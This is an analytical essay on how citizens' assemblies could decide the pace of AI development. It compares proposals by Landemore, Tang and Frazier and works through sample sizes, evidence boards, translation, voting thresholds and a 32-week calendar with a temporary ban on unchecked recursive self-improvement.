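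There are too few famous cases to separate one cause from another, and nobody has randomly assigned governments to hold assemblies. Politicians may also convene assemblies to make it easier to defend something they already want to do, in which case the assembly gets credit for a decision they would have made anyway. The successes also cost businesses little, since hardly any company depended on irradiated food and Texan customers had offered to pay for the wind power themselves. No citizens' assembly has yet stopped or delayed a technology in which investors had already invested hundreds of billions of dollars.

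## What would a serious deliberative process on AI look like?

Most plans for giving the public a say over advanced AI would let people decide how models behave or what AI is for, but few would let them decide how fast companies may build it.

### What each proposal would let people decide

Landemore and Tang come closest to having the public deliberate on the pace of AI development itself. They propose a citizens' assembly that is representative of humanity and independent of both the labs and national governments. It would serve as a witness who can assure each rival that the others are slowing down. They don't think embedded evaluators could do this alone, partly because the labs define the risk thresholds that the evaluators apply.

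Members of a citizens' assembly could not interpret an AI training log, but they could monitor AI inspectors the way election observers monitor vote counters. They could confirm that the inspectors got into the data centre, saw what they asked to see and published what they found. That would help against dishonest inspectors, but not against a data centre that no inspector knows about. Few generals in Washington or Beijing would give up a lead in AI because a hundred citizens vouched for the inspections. The assembly would probably be more useful for deciding how much to slow AI development, because that depends on how much risk people will accept.

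A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a faster plan, since there may be no time for years of meetings. It has three tiers:

1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a short draft that shows where regions disagree.
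2. People discuss the draft with each other online, in real time, with AI facilitators.
3. Over several years, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The UN convenes it.

AI companies can question people on a very large scale. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But chatbot users are a poor sample of humanity. More than two billion people are offline, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini officially operates in mainland China. The questions are also very broad. A regulator who knew what people think AI should never do would still not know whether to let a company start a particular training run.

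The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a narrower plan with stronger enforcement in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from candidates submitted by AI labs, nonprofits, universities and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would analyse the candidates and could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

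Companies could pick the least demanding of the three, which one of the companies may have written, or forgo the contracts. Frazier expects few to forgo them, partly because private customers might want the same standard, but federal sales alone may not be much of an incentive. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is 0.3% of Anthropic's current annualised revenue. A constitution also governs only how a model behaves, so it would not stop a company from training a more powerful one. The government could still use its purchasing to influence the pace of development if it bought only from companies that let outsiders stop a dangerous project.

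The Citizens' Track is a campaign to connect local deliberation with international talks. Its white paper came out on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on AI, and international bodies would create "docking points" to receive the results. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, identifies the new Global Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as opportunities. In September, the campaign was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies, according to its website, Citizens' Track on AI.

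Leaders would only have to hear, consider and engage with the communities' conclusions. That is little more than the Global Assembly on climate got in Glasgow, though a regular slot is better than a single visit. The plan's main strength is that it would build on groups people already know.

The Pro-Human Assembly of 15 September 2026 was a campaign rally. The Future of Life Institute organised it around its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which rejects a "race to replace" people. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people spent a day in a Washington ballroom listening to speakers who all wanted curbs on AI. Sanders hoped for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American labs.

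Such events may matter more than a well-designed assembly that no government has agreed to hold, even though nobody chose the audience by lot or asked it to decide anything. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on sortition and deliberation, and should look at the lasting groups through which people act together. A movement that includes both Sanders and Bannon might make Congress convene a citizens' assembly, which the assembly cannot do itself.

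### The question and the trigger

Small differences in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending partly on the wording (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Members of an assembly still have to answer the question they are given, even though they have time to notice if it is slanted.

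Assemblies also need a question they can answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that they are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and at judging afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are bad at diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Officials have to act at once in an emergency, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they may do. The public should therefore decide how sure we need to be that a model is safe before we allow it, and leave experts to assess the model itself.

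For recursive self-improvement, a suitable question might be:

*Should the law allow a company to let AI systems do most of the work of building more capable AI, when nobody outside the company can inspect that work and stop it?*

"Most of the work" needs a definition, because a company whose engineers approve a thousand AI-written changes a day could say that those engineers are still in charge. An evaluator could switch off the AI agents for a week and conclude that they were doing most of the work if progress fell by more than half.

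The process also needs a trigger. An accident would get everybody's attention, but it might come too late or lead to a panicked decision. A capability threshold is more sensible in principle, though companies would have reason to stay just under it or to measure capability in their own favor. A fixed date is hard to game but may be badly timed. A law could start the process at whichever of these came first. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic now improves its models suggests that it is already late to begin.

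### How many people, and how to choose them

If a random body of n people votes on a question that divides the public evenly, its result will usually fall within

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

of the public's. "Usually" means 95% of the time, and the public here is one that has heard the same evidence. For 100 people, this margin is 9.8 percentage points. The chance that the body contains nobody from a group that makes up a share g of the population is (1 − g)^n. For 100 people and a group of 1%, that is 0.99^100, or 37%.

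| Members | Margin of error | Chance of nobody from a 1% group | Chance of nobody from a 0.5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 37% | 61% |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.004% | 0.7% |

Canada has about 0.5% of the world's people, so a purely random world assembly of 100 would probably include no Canadians. Frazier's council of 100 would have the same problem with small groups of Americans. Even in an assembly of 1,000, a minority might not have much of a voice. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members, and if the assembly met at tables of ten, most of those ten would sit with nobody from their own group.

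Organisers can improve on a pure lottery by using balanced selection. They send invitations to random addresses and ask volunteers for their age, sex, region, education and similar traits. They then draw lots among the volunteers so that the final body matches the population on each trait. Reserving a seat for a group that makes up 1% of the population guarantees that the group is represented, but there are far more such groups than seats.

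Balancing has a smaller effect on accuracy. Suppose half the country lives in cities, where 80% of people would vote yes, and half lives elsewhere, where 20% would. Reserving 50 of 100 seats for each half reduces the margin of error from 9.8 percentage points to 1.96 × √(0.16/100), or 7.8. Few real divisions are that sharp, so the usual gain is smaller. Quadrupling the number of members would halve the margin.

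Adding members or balancing on age and region doesn't correct for differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. If people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, they will be over-represented in a body of any size. Organisers can ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and balance those too, as the UK's climate assembly did in 2020 for concern about climate change.

Some people will not reply to an official letter. Chagas (2026), in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, describes communities in Rio de Janeiro, descended from people who escaped slavery, that associate AI with surveillance. In Denver, the housing authority got people to use digital services by working through places they already trusted, while similar programmes in Atlanta went unnoticed without such help. Organisers could likewise still select people by lottery, but have librarians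 or health workers they know deliver the invitations to households that do not reply.

A body of 500 can meet as ten panels of 50 that hear the same evidence. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot, suggests parallel juries as a way to keep up with AI. Parallel panels also guard against chance results, because one persuasive member is less likely to sway ten panels than one.

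Cost is not a major obstacle. The French climate convention cost more than €33,000 per member, so a convention of 500 would cost about €17 million at that rate. By comparison, Anthropic took in more than $180 million a day in the third quarter.

### Evidence, time and languages

Frazier wants AI experts in government and industry to compile the briefing and CAISI to vet it. This would get the facts from people with access to the models, but it would also give the companies a large part in describing their own risks. CAISI is part of the administration of a president who calls those risks a hoax.

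The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a possible alternative. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen by independent review from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). But companies might object that one of its two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 pause letter.

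No single body will satisfy everyone, so it may be better to show where people disagree. Companies and their critics could each nominate half of an evidence board. Its briefing would state the facts both sides accept and include a page from each side on every point they dispute. Members could call further witnesses to question both.

The members would need several days together. In 2025, the EPFL AI Center ran a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland that had four full days to produce proposals on the whole subject, so twelve days should be ample for a single question. Frazier's three months of briefing make more sense for members who will serve two years and face many decisions.

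An American assembly would need interpreters for Spanish and a few other languages. A world assembly would be much harder, because 20 languages would require translation in 20 × 19 = 380 directions. Translating everything through English reduces that to 38, but members would hear one another only through English. Machine translation makes translation on this scale affordable, and bilingual volunteers could check the most important terms, such as "control" and "acceptable risk".

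### How far to use AI in an assembly on AI

The best tools for translating and summarising a large debate come from companies that might face restrictions as a result of it. These tools can also favour some values over others. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the apparent values of 25 frontier models with surveys in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed, and they tended to compress the world's range of moral views. A summary by such a model might leave out the views of the people the organisers had worked hardest to include.

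Landemore suggests having several models debate, so that there is a record of where they disagree. This helps less than it seems, because a few labs with similar interests make all of the best models.

AI can still do a lot of useful work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how it can synthesise contributions from far more people than the tens or hundreds in a typical assembly. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) lists multilingual access and the analysis of citizens' input among AI's uses, and says AI should support participation without replacing it. Some researchers have used models to simulate what citizens would say. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this as a substitute for real participation. If the question were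 whether AI should take over more human decisions, simulating citizens would also settle part of it in advance, by giving AI some of the deliberation.

A cautious rule would be to let AI translate, transcribe and sort, while people moderate, write and vote. Organisers should publish the original contributions next to any AI summary. If a view held by 2% of contributors is missing from the summary, someone who reads 200 random contributions has a 98% chance of finding it.

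### How to decide, and what the answer should do

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends that assemblies look for common ground that a supermajority can support. Such agreement can be easy to reach without settling much, since nearly everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity. A supermajority means more when members have to choose between things they want. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public* reports on a 2023 online deliberation about AI that counted 70% agreement as firm consensus. Participants reached it on 307 of 389 statements in one exercise, but a group of young people working on regional and cultural differences reached it on only 2 of 51.

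It is reasonable to require a two-thirds vote to permit an irreversible step. This also protects against an unlucky draw of members. If 60% of the public would favour permission after the same discussion, a body of 100 would reach two-thirds about 9% of the time, and a body of 500 about 0.1% of the time. However, the rule lets just over a third of the members block something most people want. That is easier to accept if the refusal expires after a fixed time and covers only the most dangerous version of the step.

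The proposals differ widely in how binding the results would be. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that violate it face some consequences. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. But the United States has most of the chips, so this would put the least pressure on it, even though its participation matters most. Frazier's council would affect only companies that want to sell to the government.

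An assembly's answer would have more force if a legislature decided beforehand what would happen after each possible vote. Congress bound itself in a similar way with a 1990 law on closing military bases. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted them down within 45 days.

An assembly that Congress creates and can overrule would also partly answer a complaint about Landemore's wider programme. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of her book *Politics Without Politicians*, argues that replacing elected politicians with people drawn by lot would be undemocratic. If Congress keeps the final say, voters can still punish elected politicians for the result.

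### One possible calendar

Suppose Congress passed a law that put the question about recursive self-improvement to 500 Americans. If 3% of those invited replied, 100,000 letters would produce 3,000 volunteers, or six for each seat.

| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Congress passes the law, and a temporary ban on unchecked recursive self-improvement takes effect the same day. |
| 1–6 | An independent office sends the invitations. The evidence board writes the briefing and publishes a draft for comment. |
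| 7–8 | The office draws 500 members and some reserves, and divides them into ten panels of 50. |
| 9–16 | The panels meet on four weekends to hear and question witnesses. |
| 17–20 | On two more weekends, members discuss the question and write down their reasons. |
| 21 | All 500 vote by secret ballot on the same day. |
| 22–23 | The office publishes the result, the reasons and a minority report. |
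| 24–32 | If at least two-thirds voted to permit the step, the ban lapses after 60 days unless Congress votes to keep it. Otherwise it stays for two years, unless Congress repeals it. |

After two years, a new assembly would reconsider the question. Most of the first assembly's members would return once, a year after the vote, to report on whether companies and officials had done what the law required. The new assembly could meet sooner if the evidence changed in a major way, such as the discovery of a reliable way to stop a runaway system.

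President Trump would almost certainly veto such a law, so supporters would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could run a similar process sooner, although companies might move the research to another state.

Other countries could put the same question and briefing to their own panels. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The panels' answers would not bind American companies, but they would show whether people elsewhere judged the risk the same way. The countries could also refuse to buy from companies that took the step anyway.

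### What holds development back for 32 weeks?

A 32-week process would be fast by democratic standards but slow compared with AI development. In Ireland, more than two years passed between the assembly's first weekend on abortion and a new law. But if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, it triples in 32 weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, so members might hear evidence about one model and vote after two newer ones had come out. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, 32 weeks is 41% of the time between AI that automates programming and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.

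A standing body like Frazier's council could save several weeks because its members would already be trained. But they would work on AI policy for two years, which would give lobbyists time to approach them, and they may start to think like insiders. Keeping a fresh pool of volunteers and an up-to-date briefing ready would save almost as much time with less of that risk.

Even a fast process needs a temporary ban. Without one, companies could take the step while 500 people were discussing it, and a company that expected to lose the vote would have reason to hurry. The ban in the calendar would let companies use AI in their research as long as outside evaluators could inspect the work and stop it. Inspectors would need the same tools as for any other slowdown. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days after each much more capable model could be part of the ban, but it would not cover 32 weeks unless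 the agency extended it. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks for more, including a halt to recursive self-improvement and a requirement that companies get a licence before they develop a system.

House Speaker Mike Johnson made the usual objection when he told CNN in September that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium, WKAR reports. If American companies stopped all development for 32 weeks, they might well lose their whole lead, which ChinaTalk puts at six to seven months. The temporary ban should shrink that lead much less, because supervised research would continue. How much less depends on how far supervision slows researchers down, which nobody has measured.

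Officials would also need to deal with emergencies before the assembly voted. The law could let them suspend a training run or cut off a model's internet access for 30 days, with a judge's approval for anything longer. The assembly could then decide whether those limits should be stricter or looser next time.

### How it could fail, and how anyone would notice

Whoever pays for an assembly can influence it. Landemore's September plan is independent of the labs, but the August plan would run on their chatbots and includes a request for help addressed by name to Amodei, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Campaign groups could also capture a process by paying for it and choosing only alarming speakers. The usual remedy is public money, perhaps from a tax on large computing clusters, provided before anyone knows the result. A register of every payment to organisers and members, and of the jobs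 they take in the following years, would make capture easier to spot. It wouldn't remove every interest, because many Americans with a pension fund own a little of Anthropic now that it has gone public.

A briefing that steers members is harder to notice because they may be satisfied with it. Organisers could test for steering by giving five of the ten panels the companies' case first and the other five the critics' case first. A large difference between the two halves' votes would suggest that the order mattered. But with 250 people in each half, a gap of less than about nine percentage points could easily be chance, and that threshold would be higher if members of a panel influenced one another. The test would also miss any fact that both sides left out, so members need the right to call witnesses whom neither side suggested.

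The most common failure, and the easiest to see, is that officials ignore the advice. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essays include warnings that online platforms can generate engagement without real influence. An assembly's organisers can promise a written reply to every recommendation by a fixed date, but France's ministers replied at length and still weakened many proposals. Writing the consequences into law is a stronger safeguard, but Congress can repeal the law, and an administration that dislikes the ban can fail to enforce it.

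Including people who live under authoritarian rule would be difficult mainly for a world assembly. About 17 of its 100 members would live in China, and perhaps a quarter would live in closed autocracies. Their governments could stop them from taking part, handpick them, or punish them for what they said. Secret ballots and anonymous online sessions would help people who can connect safely. Warning signs of coercion would include suspiciously similar answers from one country, or a large gap between what its members said in public and how the whole assembly voted in secret. The organisers would then have to choose between counting votes that may not be free and leaving out a sixth of humanity. Without China, the assembly could hardly serve as the witness that Landemore and Tang want, because the Chinese government would have no reason to trust it.

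Some facts about AI are too dangerous to publish, such as how a model helped to design a pathogen. Assembly members usually need to know only that it happened and how likely it is to happen again, but they would have to trust whoever told them. Ten members drawn by lot could read the secret evidence and tell the rest whether the public briefing was fair. But security clearances can take months and would exclude some people whom the lottery was meant to include. Publishing the number of questions that witnesses refused to answer would at least show how much information members lacked when they made their decision. If the number was high, the assembly could vote that it did not know enough to permit the step.

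Finally, an assembly can be a way to avoid a decision. A company might welcome one if it could keep training in the meantime, and a campaign group might want one to last forever if a ban was in force. Missed dates and late additions to the question would be the clearest signs of stalling. The calendar guards against both tactics by setting the deadlines in law. If the assembly fails to reach a decision, the ban lasts two years and then expires unless a new vote extends it. The calendar offers less protection against a lawsuit, because a judge who suspended the temporary ban would leave companies free to take the step while the members were still debating it.
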